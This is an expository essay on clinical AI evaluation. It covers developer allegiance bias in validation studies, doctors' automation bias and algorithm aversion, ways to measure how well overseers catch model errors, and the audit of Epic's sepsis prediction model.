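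More than 80 studies of nine widely used violence risk tools show a larger gap. The measure is the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds that a tool flags someone who went on to offend with the odds that it flags someone who did not. A useless tool scores 1. Studies with one of the tool's designers among the authors gave a ratio of 6.22, compared with 3.08 for other studies. But the designers supplied only 12 of the 104 samples, and the gap was no longer clear when people rated as moderate risk counted as low risk instead of high risk. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors declared this as a conflict of interest, although several of the journals asked for such declarations.

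The designers' results also agreed closely with one another, while the outsiders' results varied widely. Designers may use their tool the same way every time or publish only the results they expected.

Doctors use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions, to screen patients for depression. Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, compared studies linked to its developers with independent ones. When scored with a rule taken from the diagnostic criteria for depression, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity (the share of depressed patients it detects) of 0.77 in the seven linked studies and 0.48 in the 20 independent ones. Its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears) was 0.94 in both groups. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two measures, was 64.40 in the linked studies and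 15.05 in the independent ones.

A difference that size would change how a clinic used the questionnaire. Of 100 depressed patients, it would detect 77 according to the linked studies but fewer than half according to the independent ones. Doctors can also add up the points and treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of depression. The gap was smaller with this method. Sensitivity was 0.87 in linked studies and 0.76 in independent ones, and the diagnostic odds ratios were 49.31 and 24.96. Specificity was again almost equal.

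Manea and colleagues looked for explanations other than developer bias and found some. In the comparison that used the diagnostic rule, all five linked studies in other languages had an appropriate translation, but only six of the eleven independent ones reported having one. The linked studies were also more likely to give patients the questionnaire and the diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other. During a longer gap, people can recover or become ill, so a questionnaire result that was right at the time looks wrong. In the comparison that used the points total, however, more of the independent studies made sure that whoever interpreted the questionnaire did not know the patient's diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis can make a test look more accurate than it is.

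The difference persisted among studies in English or with an adequate translation, and among studies that used the same diagnostic interview, so translation and the choice of interview did not explain all of it. Manea and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm a bias nor rule one out, which seems right given that one comparison had only seven linked studies and the other only five.

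### AI that detects fractures

Researchers studying AI products have so far looked more at who paid for a study than at who wrote it. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of software that finds fractures on X-rays. Fifteen tested the software without a doctor. Among these, sensitivity was 0.94 and specificity 0.86 in the four with industry funding, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 in the other eleven. The confidence intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test the differences statistically.

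One figure was higher in the funded studies and the other was lower, which is what happens when software uses a different threshold. A fracture model typically gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fractures but also flags more healthy bones. If companies had simply inflated their results, both figures should have been higher.

Suppose a hospital runs such software on 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a fracture. The software would find 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms at the accuracy reported in the funded studies, compared with 178 fractures and 80 false alarms at the accuracy reported in the unfunded studies. The funded figures are better for a hospital that is most worried about missing fractures, but worse for one whose radiologists are already overworked. The average of sensitivity and specificity is almost the same in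 both groups, at about 0.90. The diagnostic odds ratio from the same figures is still higher for the funded studies, at about 96 against 73, so their results may also be somewhat inflated.

This pattern could have arisen without anyone moving a threshold, because the two groups of studies also differed in their products, their patients and how they established the right answer. Most studies compared the software with experts' readings of the same X-rays. Two unfunded studies compared it with computed tomography (CT), which shows some fractures that are invisible on an X-ray. These two reported the lowest sensitivities, 0.42 for one product and 0.72 for another. The lower sensitivity of the unfunded group may therefore come partly from a harder test.

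The choice of reference standard would matter a lot for the scaphoid model. A panel of experts who see only the X-ray will miss the occult fractures, so the model will be scored as correct when it misses them too. An evaluator who wanted a flattering result would have reason to use such a panel. But a panel is also cheaper than scanning everyone, and nine of the eleven unfunded studies relied on X-rays as well.

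Husarek and colleagues describe the effect of funding as small, but warn that sponsors may report selectively or choose patients who suit their product. The warning is fair, but if sponsors did this, they did not hide the extra false alarms.

Funding is also a poor guide to who evaluated a product. A company may pay for an evaluation by a university team that has never seen the code, and its own staff may write a paper without a specific grant. A hospital may study its own model without industry money, so Husarek and colleagues' method would classify the scaphoid fellow's paper as unfunded.

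Funding can be a misleading guide to whether a study is independent. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 131 studies of software that analyses images of the eye, 81 of them linked to the manufacturer. In 80 studies, at least one author was affiliated with the manufacturer, but the manufacturer had directly funded only 14. Anyone who sorted the studies by direct funding alone would have counted 67 of the 81 as independent.

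### How much of the evidence is independent

By that count, about 38% of the published studies of eye products were independent of the manufacturer. The review covered 36 products approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Seven had no published evidence of how well they worked, and another eight had only one study. Just ten of the 131 studies compared two or more products directly. The AI's output affected patients' care in 11 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial.

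The figures for X-ray software depend heavily on how independence is defined. Eleven of the 17 fracture studies had no industry funding, but Husarek and colleagues also cite a figure of only 6% for the share of scientific analyses of AI products that are independent. Of the seven fracture products they identified, two, OsteoDetect and RBfracture, had been examined only by their developers.

A hospital can't ignore developers' studies, because for some products there are no others. It could correct for the developer effect if it knew how large the effect was and what caused it. A hospital that expected developers to exaggerate would lower its estimate of the benefit everywhere. If it thought developers were just better at running their own systems, it would lower the estimate only for places where the developer would not be involved.

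### Self-interest or better delivery

Criminologists have argued at length about which of these is right. Eleven of the twelve earlier reviews that checked found that programmes to reduce crime appeared more effective when the evaluator helped run them. In a further 300 randomised trials of programmes for individuals, evaluators with great influence over the programme also reported consistently larger effects than other evaluators, often much larger.

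Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that conflicts of interest might produce these differences and that the evidence could not rule this out. Criminologists call this the cynical view, though "the self-interest explanation" is more neutral. If conflicts of interest do produce the differences, nobody can tell how well a programme performs without knowing the size of the bias. Research money may also go to fields where bias is common instead of to fields with better programmes, and new researchers have a reason to copy the practices that produce impressive results.

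A developer with a stake in the result can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, emphasise the one outcome that improved, or choose patients who are easy to help. Most of these choices feel reasonable to the developer at the time. Some of the bias may not come from self-interest, as with the scaphoid fellow's plaster cast rule.

According to the high-fidelity explanation, the developers' better results are real. Developers know how their software works and where it fits into a doctor's day. They can train the staff, notice that an alert appears on a screen nobody looks at, and fix it the same afternoon. Better delivery could produce large differences. Across more than 500 studies of prevention programmes, well-run programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly run ones.

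Developers and outsiders have disagreed about two American programmes for young people, and the two cases support different explanations. Project ALERT teaches school pupils to avoid drugs. Its developers found that it delayed smoking and marijuana use when teachers delivered it, but outsiders found no effect when adults and teenagers hired from elsewhere delivered it. The outsiders later found some effects in groups whose leaders were conscientious, sociable and confident, which fits the high-fidelity explanation. Reconnecting Youth brings together teenagers at high risk of drug use. Outsiders found that it increased harmful behaviour and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely, so poor delivery cannot explain the result.

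The violence risk tools offer weak evidence against the high-fidelity explanation. If designers did better because they trained their raters more carefully, training should also have been associated with accuracy in other studies, and there was no clear sign that it was. The evidence is weak because only about a third of the samples came with any information about training.

### Whether outsiders are biased too

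Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang, two criminologists who had developed and tested programmes themselves, objected that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. In their reply, *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (2009), they suggested that the developer effect might really be a "prosecutor's effect". An outside evaluator may dislike the people under evaluation, enjoy disproving a popular programme or expect bad news to attract more attention. Sherman and Strang also pointed out that cause and effect could run the other way, since developers may choose to work in places where they can already see that the staff are competent.

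Their example of an outsider's mistake is a 1970s experiment in Kansas City that became famous for finding that police patrols made no difference to crime. The evaluators had in fact seen substantial changes in robbery, but with only 15 patrol areas the changes were not statistically significant. About two decades later, a larger trial with 110 high-crime locations found the opposite. Similarly, an outside evaluation of the wrist model on only 20 fractures could produce a null result because it tested too few patients, and a hospital could mistake that result for evidence that the model doesn't work.

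Sherman and Strang also gave an example from their own work in which developers reported worse results than outsiders. They had designed trials of restorative justice conferences, where offenders discuss a crime with the people it affected. They analysed four trials in Canberra themselves and found no overall effect on reconvictions. Independent evaluators analysed eight other trials, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found a small but clear reduction of 0.19 standard deviations.

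This shows that developers don't always flatter their own programmes, but it is much weaker as a test of the two explanations, as Sherman and Strang acknowledge. The conferences mostly replaced prosecution in Canberra but mostly came on top of it in Britain. The Canberra police also went through several changes of leadership, and Aboriginal offenders there reacted very badly to the conferences.

The British result was also probably not fully independent. Sherman and Strang directed the seven British trials, and the government asked them to comment on the evaluators' draft report. The draft measured whether offenders were reconvicted at all. Sherman said that this was biased against finding a benefit and suggested counting how often they were reconvicted. The lead evaluator added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions and a statistically significant pattern across the trials.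 The suggestion may well have been right, and it shows what a developer can contribute. But an outsider who reads only the final figure would not know that a developer had asked for the analysis.

Sherman and Strang say that almost none of these details had appeared in their published reports, and that they sometimes considered themselves developers and sometimes evaluators. Any review that classifies studies from the published papers will therefore put some in the wrong group. Random mistakes would usually make the developer effect look smaller than it is, because each group would contain some of the other's studies. Roshanov and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind the trials they reviewed to check such details, but received answers for only 57% of the trials.

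Policing has also produced evidence against a general developer effect. In 42 evaluations of leading strategies, such as sending extra patrols to places with a lot of crime, greater involvement by the researcher was not associated with larger effects. Involvement included helping to design the strategy, monitoring how officers carried it out and solving problems. This is some evidence against the self-interest explanation, but also against the high-fidelity explanation, since both predict larger effects when researchers help to run a programme. Researchers may have become most involved where the police were struggling, in which case their help could have brought a weak project up to the average. They may also have had less to gain from a good result than in fields where developers sell licences or manuals.

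### Studies that could separate the explanations

The explanations are hard to tell apart because the same people usually deliver a system and judge the results. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to independently vary who does each job. The table shows the results each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the developer effect.

| Who installs and supports the system | Who designs the test and analyses it | Self-interest explanation | High-fidelity explanation |
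|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Better result | Better result |
| Developer | Outsider | Worse result | Better result |
| Outsider | Developer | Better result | Worse result |
| Outsider | Outsider | Worse result | Worse result |

Existing reviews mostly compare the first row with the last, and both explanations predict the same result for that comparison. The British restorative justice trials belong in the second row. Their good results fit the high-fidelity explanation, but there were no matching trials in the other rows to compare them with.

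A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to two groups. For the wrist model, the developers would install the software and train the staff at ten hospitals, and outsiders with the manual would do the same at ten others. An independent team would then measure missed fractures at all twenty, without knowing who had set up the software at each. If the first ten missed fewer fractures, the developers' help would be the likely reason. Few makers of a small hospital tool could afford such a test.

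Having two teams analyse the same data would cost much less. The developers and an outside team would each receive the raw records from one trial and estimate the benefit without seeing the other's work. Since the system and its delivery would be identical, any difference between the estimates would come from the analysis. A third party would need to examine the choices that led to the difference, because the developers might be more lenient or the outsiders too harsh. This design would not detect bias already in the data, such as any caused by the missing plaster casts.

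Registering trials in advance would help show whether developers hide bad results. If they state their main outcome before the trial and publish it whatever the result, they have much less freedom to report selectively. If the developer effect were smaller among registered trials, that would support the self-interest explanation. Reviewers can also look for signs that small studies with poor results are missing from the literature, but the usual methods need at least ten studies, and Manea and colleagues had too few linked studies to use them.

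Researchers could test the high-fidelity explanation by recording how closely staff followed the developer's instructions. In a trial of decision support, they might record how many doctors saw the advice, how many had been trained and how often the software failed. The explanation would gain support if outsiders' results came close to the developers' wherever delivery was good. The results from Project ALERT fit this pattern.

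Better delivery can explain much less of a developer's advantage in a test of accuracy on stored X-rays, because the evaluator runs the software on the files and counts the errors without having to persuade a doctor to do anything. An outsider could still use an old version, the wrong type of image or patients the software wasn't intended for, but other people can check these things afterwards. A large developer effect in such tests would therefore be harder to excuse than one in trials of decision support, where success depends on what busy people do. Evaluators could show whether the choice of threshold accounts for the difference by publishing sensitivity and specificity at every threshold instead of only one.

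### What hospitals can do in the meantime

A hospital that buys a system usually doesn't need to know why its developers reported better results than outsiders did. Suppose the developers of a wrist model report that it prevents ten missed fractures in every 1,000 patients, while outsiders report five. If the developers exaggerated, or if they were better at running the model but won't help the hospital run it, the hospital should expect about five. Without that help, it should expect more only if the outsiders were too harsh or tested the model badly, which is worth checking when a trial was small.

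The explanation matters more for the hospital where the developers work, because the true figure there could be either five or ten. The hospital can find out which by letting the fellow install the model, train the doctors and deal with problems while someone else chooses the outcome, draws the sample and counts the missed fractures. The result would then still include whatever the fellow's knowledge adds, but the fellow couldn't influence how it is measured.

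The evidence doesn't show who should evaluate a model in its developer's place. The reviews sort evaluators only into developers and everyone else, so they don't show whether an outsider who builds similar models is a better judge than one who has built nothing, or whether a developer's rivals report even lower results than other outsiders do.

Even an honest and accurate result may not last. If the wrist model works well because the fellow keeps fixing it, its performance may fall when the fellow leaves. So the hospital should measure it again a few months later, with whoever is maintaining it by then.

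## Whether technical knowledge protects against over-reliance on AI

Even when a hospital has tested a model well, doctors still have to decide whether to believe its output for each patient. One would expect doctors who have studied how such models work, or have built one, to notice mistakes more often than their colleagues. Experiments on automation bias show that doctors still rely too much on AI after being trained to use it. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether this training reduces over-reliance at all, and their participants judged systems that other people had built.

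### Doctors trained to question AI

The closest test is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and appeared in NEJM AI. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to the usual reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

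*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registered plan, explains the scoring. For each case, the doctors listed three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the chosen diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

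These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If so, and if the two groups did equally well on the other three, each flawed recommendation lowered the average score on its case by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger. According to the trial's entry in a public register, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

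The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to over-reliance on AI. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost more than 14 points, the same number, or even fewer if the course made people more comfortable with the tool without making them better at checking it.

There was also no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups could come partly from bad advice lowering scores and partly from good advice raising them. If a doctor who scored 73% with the flawed recommendations would also have scored 73% alone, the recommendations did not lower that doctor's score.

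A larger American study did measure how clinicians performed alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues gave 572 clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including their chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, and a deliberately biased one lowered it to 61.7%. The drop was about four times the size of the gain, but that ratio depends on how bad the researchers made the biased model.

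Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation of the model's prediction, based on the X-ray. Their accuracy with the biased model was 63.9%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. But two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Clinician-developers who are used to reading heatmaps, as Zech was, might have benefited more from the explanations.

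Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu criticize the trial in Pakistan for a different reason. They argue that bad information from any source would have this effect. A wrong note from a senior colleague would probably have lowered the scores too. To show that doctors are especially ready to believe AI, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same wrong advice under a consultant's name. The criticism matters less to a hospital deciding how to supervise a model, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whichever source the doctor trusted.

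Learning about AI is also different from building it. Twenty hours of training is about a week and a half of a fellow's time in the NHS programme, and a doctor can't learn from a general course on language models which of six recommendations is wrong. Someone who had built the system might know where it tends to fail.

A later trial suggests that such specific knowledge is useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three other language models rated ChatGPT's recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial didn't test the two cues separately, so the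 improvement may not be due to the traffic light alone. Still, doctors who had already learned to be careful did better when they also had some indication of when to be careful. The builder of the wrist model has a similar cue from memory if they know that it does badly on children, but only for weaknesses they have already found.

### Clinical experience and practice with failures

Research on automation bias began well before language models, much of it in aviation and industrial control rooms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no warning, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. Experts and novices made both kinds of error, and the review concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.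 These findings don't mean that experts are as susceptible as novices or that training makes no difference.

More experienced radiologists seem to resist bad advice better. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

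These groups differed in their experience of mammograms, not of AI. A very experienced radiologist can form a firm opinion of the image and check the AI's suggestion against it, which a beginner is less able to do. If this protected the experienced radiologists, a hospital choosing someone to check individual outputs should look for clinical experience before programming skill. A senior radiographer who had never trained a model might catch more of the wrist model's errors than a junior doctor who had.

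The percentages may not apply to hospital practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility. A real product that was wrong on 30% of images would probably lose its users' trust. The researchers also acknowledged that they hadn't compared these results with readings done without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

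Bad advice can also affect where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias depends largely on attention. Knowing how a neural network works is of little use to a doctor who has stopped examining the relevant part of the image, unless it makes them look again.

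Experiencing a system's failures is a more promising safeguard. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants had alarms fail to sound, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as often.

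A warning protected people less well than experience did, and experience protected them only against the kind of failure they had seen. Builders see far more failures while developing a model than a user would see in a short course. The scaphoid fellow who has watched the model miss fractures in children's wrists will probably be careful about relying on it for children. But the fellow has never seen it fail on a wrist in a plaster cast, because the fellow removed those images at the start.

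### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might also learn a system's faults from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

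The AI's labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive". Doctors who later rated the AI as less reliable had followed its labels about as much as the others. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, but the doctors did not realise this.

The doctors had no reason at first to doubt the labels, so some trust was sensible. They struggled to draw a conclusion from 60 separate results, which is hard to do from memory. A table of the number of recoveries for each label, with and without the drug, would have made the fault fairly obvious. Someone trained in statistics is more likely to make such a table, so technical knowledge probably helps more with monitoring a model over months than with judging its output for one patient.

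Most of this evidence comes from artificial cases in which researchers made the AI wrong unusually often. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a trial with real consultations. If doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it, but a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, though the analysis didn't examine what they did when it was wrong.

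### Technical knowledge and confidence

People who check an AI system also need to judge how well they are checking it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. The participants solved 13 on average but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of people who had worked alone solved about 9.5. ChatGPT by itself averaged slightly more than the participants who used it.

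Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly were slightly more confident in their answers and overestimated their scores by more, although they solved no more problems. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so many knowledgeable people still judged their scores accurately.

A second experiment, in which 245 people used ChatGPT, gave almost the same correlation (0.20), even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates. This time, people with more technical understanding were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The first experiment had shown a weak tendency in the same direction, but that could have been chance.

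Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data show only a correlation. Because participants assessed their own AI knowledge, people who think well of themselves may have rated themselves highly on both AI and logic. Testing their AI knowledge directly would help rule this out.

It is also doubtful that AI caused the overestimation. In the second experiment, 207 people worked without it and overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems, compared with 3.8 for those who used ChatGPT. People seem to judge their performance on these problems poorly with or without AI.

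The two experiments are weak evidence about clinician-developers, because the participants were members of the public solving puzzles and probably few had built a model. A fellow who has measured the wrist model's miss rate has had feedback that might correct overconfidence. But neither experiment suggests that people who consider themselves technically knowledgeable are better at noticing when they and the AI have gone wrong, so a hospital shouldn't take a doctor's confidence with AI as a sign that the doctor checks it well.

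### Rejecting sound advice

A doctor who distrusted all of a model's outputs would never be misled by a wrong one, but would also get no benefit from the model. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a useful algorithm "algorithm aversion". *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who had watched an algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

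Clinicians may be particularly prone to AI aversion. According to a JAMA essay that Medical Economics covered in August 2026, this aversion appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The Medical Economics article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. If a model is more accurate than its overseer, many of the overseer's corrections will be mistakes.

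Doctors both follow wrong advice and reject right advice. Both errors are to be expected when a doctor can't tell which recommendations are wrong. A doctor who trusts the system more will reject fewer good recommendations but accept more bad ones. Both errors fall together only if the doctor gets better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Control over an algorithm also affects how readily people use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reports three later experiments in which Dietvorst and the same colleagues let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their results improved. The improvement would be expected if the algorithm forecast better than they did, but the same willingness to use a poor algorithm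 would have made their forecasts worse.

A clinician-developer can change much more than a forecast. The scaphoid fellow, for example, can alter the training images, the labels and the threshold at which the model reports a fracture. If making a small adjustment makes people more willing to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, months of adjustments might make a builder even more willing. The fellow might then tolerate errors in the wrist model that would discourage them from using a vendor's product.

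This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were adjusting the results of someone else's algorithm and choosing whether to use it, not looking for its errors. A feeling of control is also different from an attachment to one's own work, and building a model may produce both. Builders also see their model fail repeatedly, which might make them trust it less, based on the earlier research on algorithm aversion. The experiments don't show whether this outweighs the effects of control and attachment in someone who has built the system.

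### Why an overseer needs two scores

An invented example shows why counting the errors someone catches is not enough. Suppose the wrist model reports "no fracture" for 200 patients. Whenever a doctor rejects that output, the patient gets a splint and an MRI scan, which establishes whether the wrist is broken. A suspicious doctor rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones, while a trusting doctor rejects 50% and 5%. The table adds up each doctor's missed fractures and unnecessary scans, first if the model has missed 20 fractures and then if it has missed 100.

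| Overseer (invented figures) | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Total mistakes if 20 outputs are wrong | Total mistakes if 100 outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious doctor | 90% | 30% | 2 missed + 54 scans = 56 | 10 missed + 30 scans = 40 |
| Trusting doctor | 50% | 5% | 10 missed + 9 scans = 19 | 50 missed + 5 scans = 55 |
| No checking | 0% | 0% | 20 missed | 100 missed |

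When the model gives 20 wrong outputs, the suspicious doctor makes nearly three times as many mistakes in total as the trusting one, and more than the model would make without anyone checking it. If the hospital counted only the errors caught, the suspicious doctor would look much better in both cases, and a doctor who sent everyone for a scan would get a perfect score.

The hospital may still prefer the suspicious doctor, who finds eight more fractures but causes 45 more unnecessary scans. The choice depends on how much harm a missed fracture does and how many scans the hospital can afford, and the hospital can only make it if it knows both figures.

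The two doctors are in fact about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Psychologists measure this ability with a quantity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. The suspicious doctor has a d′ of 1.8 and the trusting doctor 1.6. The large difference in errors caught comes almost entirely from how willing each doctor is to reject an output. A course that taught doctors to distrust AI could produce the same difference without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

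The example also shows that planting many errors in an experiment can make indiscriminate suspicion look better than it would be in practice. If half the outputs are wrong, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the suspicious doctor makes fewer mistakes than the trusting one. At a more realistic error rate of 10%, the trusting doctor makes fewer. As models improve and errors become rarer, indiscriminate suspicion will cause more mistakes.

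### An experiment with builders

To find out whether builders are better overseers, researchers would need to compare them with other clinicians, both on the builders' own system and on somebody else's. They could begin with two models that do similar work but come from different teams, such as the scaphoid model and one that finds ankle fractures. The participants would be clinicians who had built the scaphoid model, clinicians who had built the ankle model, and clinicians of the same specialties and seniority who had built neither. Everyone would review outputs from both models.

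If the ankle team caught more errors on the wrist images than the clinicians who had built nothing, without rejecting more of the correct outputs, technical skill would seem to carry over from one system to another. If the wrist team did better still, knowledge of the particular model would help too. If the wrist team did worse than the ankle team, this would suggest that building a system makes people less critical of it. Repeating the comparison on the ankle images would guard against the possibility that one team simply had better clinicians.

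To avoid putting patients at risk, researchers could use stored X-rays from patients whose diagnosis a later MRI scan had settled. As far as possible, the errors should be ones the models had really made, because the builders might recognise an invented error as untypical of their model, an advantage they wouldn't have on the wards. About one output in ten should be wrong, and participants should not know the proportion.

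The errors should include some that the builders already knew about, such as missed fractures in children, and some that never came up during development, such as missed fractures under plaster casts. The experiments on missed alarms suggest that builders will do well on the familiar errors but no better than anyone else on the others. Another group of non-builders could receive the builders' written list of known weaknesses. If this group caught as many errors as the builders, a hospital could use the builders' knowledge without having them check their own model.

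Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Half the participants should therefore record a diagnosis before seeing the model's output, and the other half should see the output at once, as they often would in practice. Everyone should also read some X-rays without AI, to show whether a group that caught more errors was better at checking AI or just better at reading X-rays.

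The main obstacle is finding enough builders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% and 70% of errors, the researchers would need 93 decisions about wrong outputs in each group, by the standard formula, if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so it would be safer to double that number. If each participant reviewed 60 outputs from each model, six of them wrong, every group would need about 31 people. A hospital model may have only two or three clinicians among its builders, so the experiment would have to pool pairs of models from a dozen or more hospitals. The NHS fellowship's whole third cohort would barely have filled one group, and not all fellows build anything.

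Oversight involves more than reviewing outputs. With little extra effort, the same participants could each review a validation report for both models. The report would contain a planted fault, such as a test set from which every patient in a cast had been removed.

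## Who found the faults in clinical decision support

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from systems that have already failed. For each one, it helps to know who built it, who checked it, what access the checker had and how long the fault went unnoticed. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis at first.

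### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. The company developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 stays in their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). The model raised an alert for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

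Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains how the audit came about. Michigan's health system had asked Karandeep Singh, a physician, to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning. Singh became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. His hospital licensed the sepsis model, but nobody had validated it independently. As a customer, the hospital had the model's scores and the patients' records, which were enough to test it.

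The audit appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. Its data ended in October 2019, so the evidence had been in the hospital's records for more than a year and a half.

### What counted as sepsis

Singh said that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A model developed this way may learn to recognise patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which is of little use to those doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the national public health agency.

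Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the late scores each time. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

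| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An evaluator could therefore describe the same model in the same hospital as very good or no better than guessing. The bottom row matters most to a doctor, because an alert adds little once treatment has begun.

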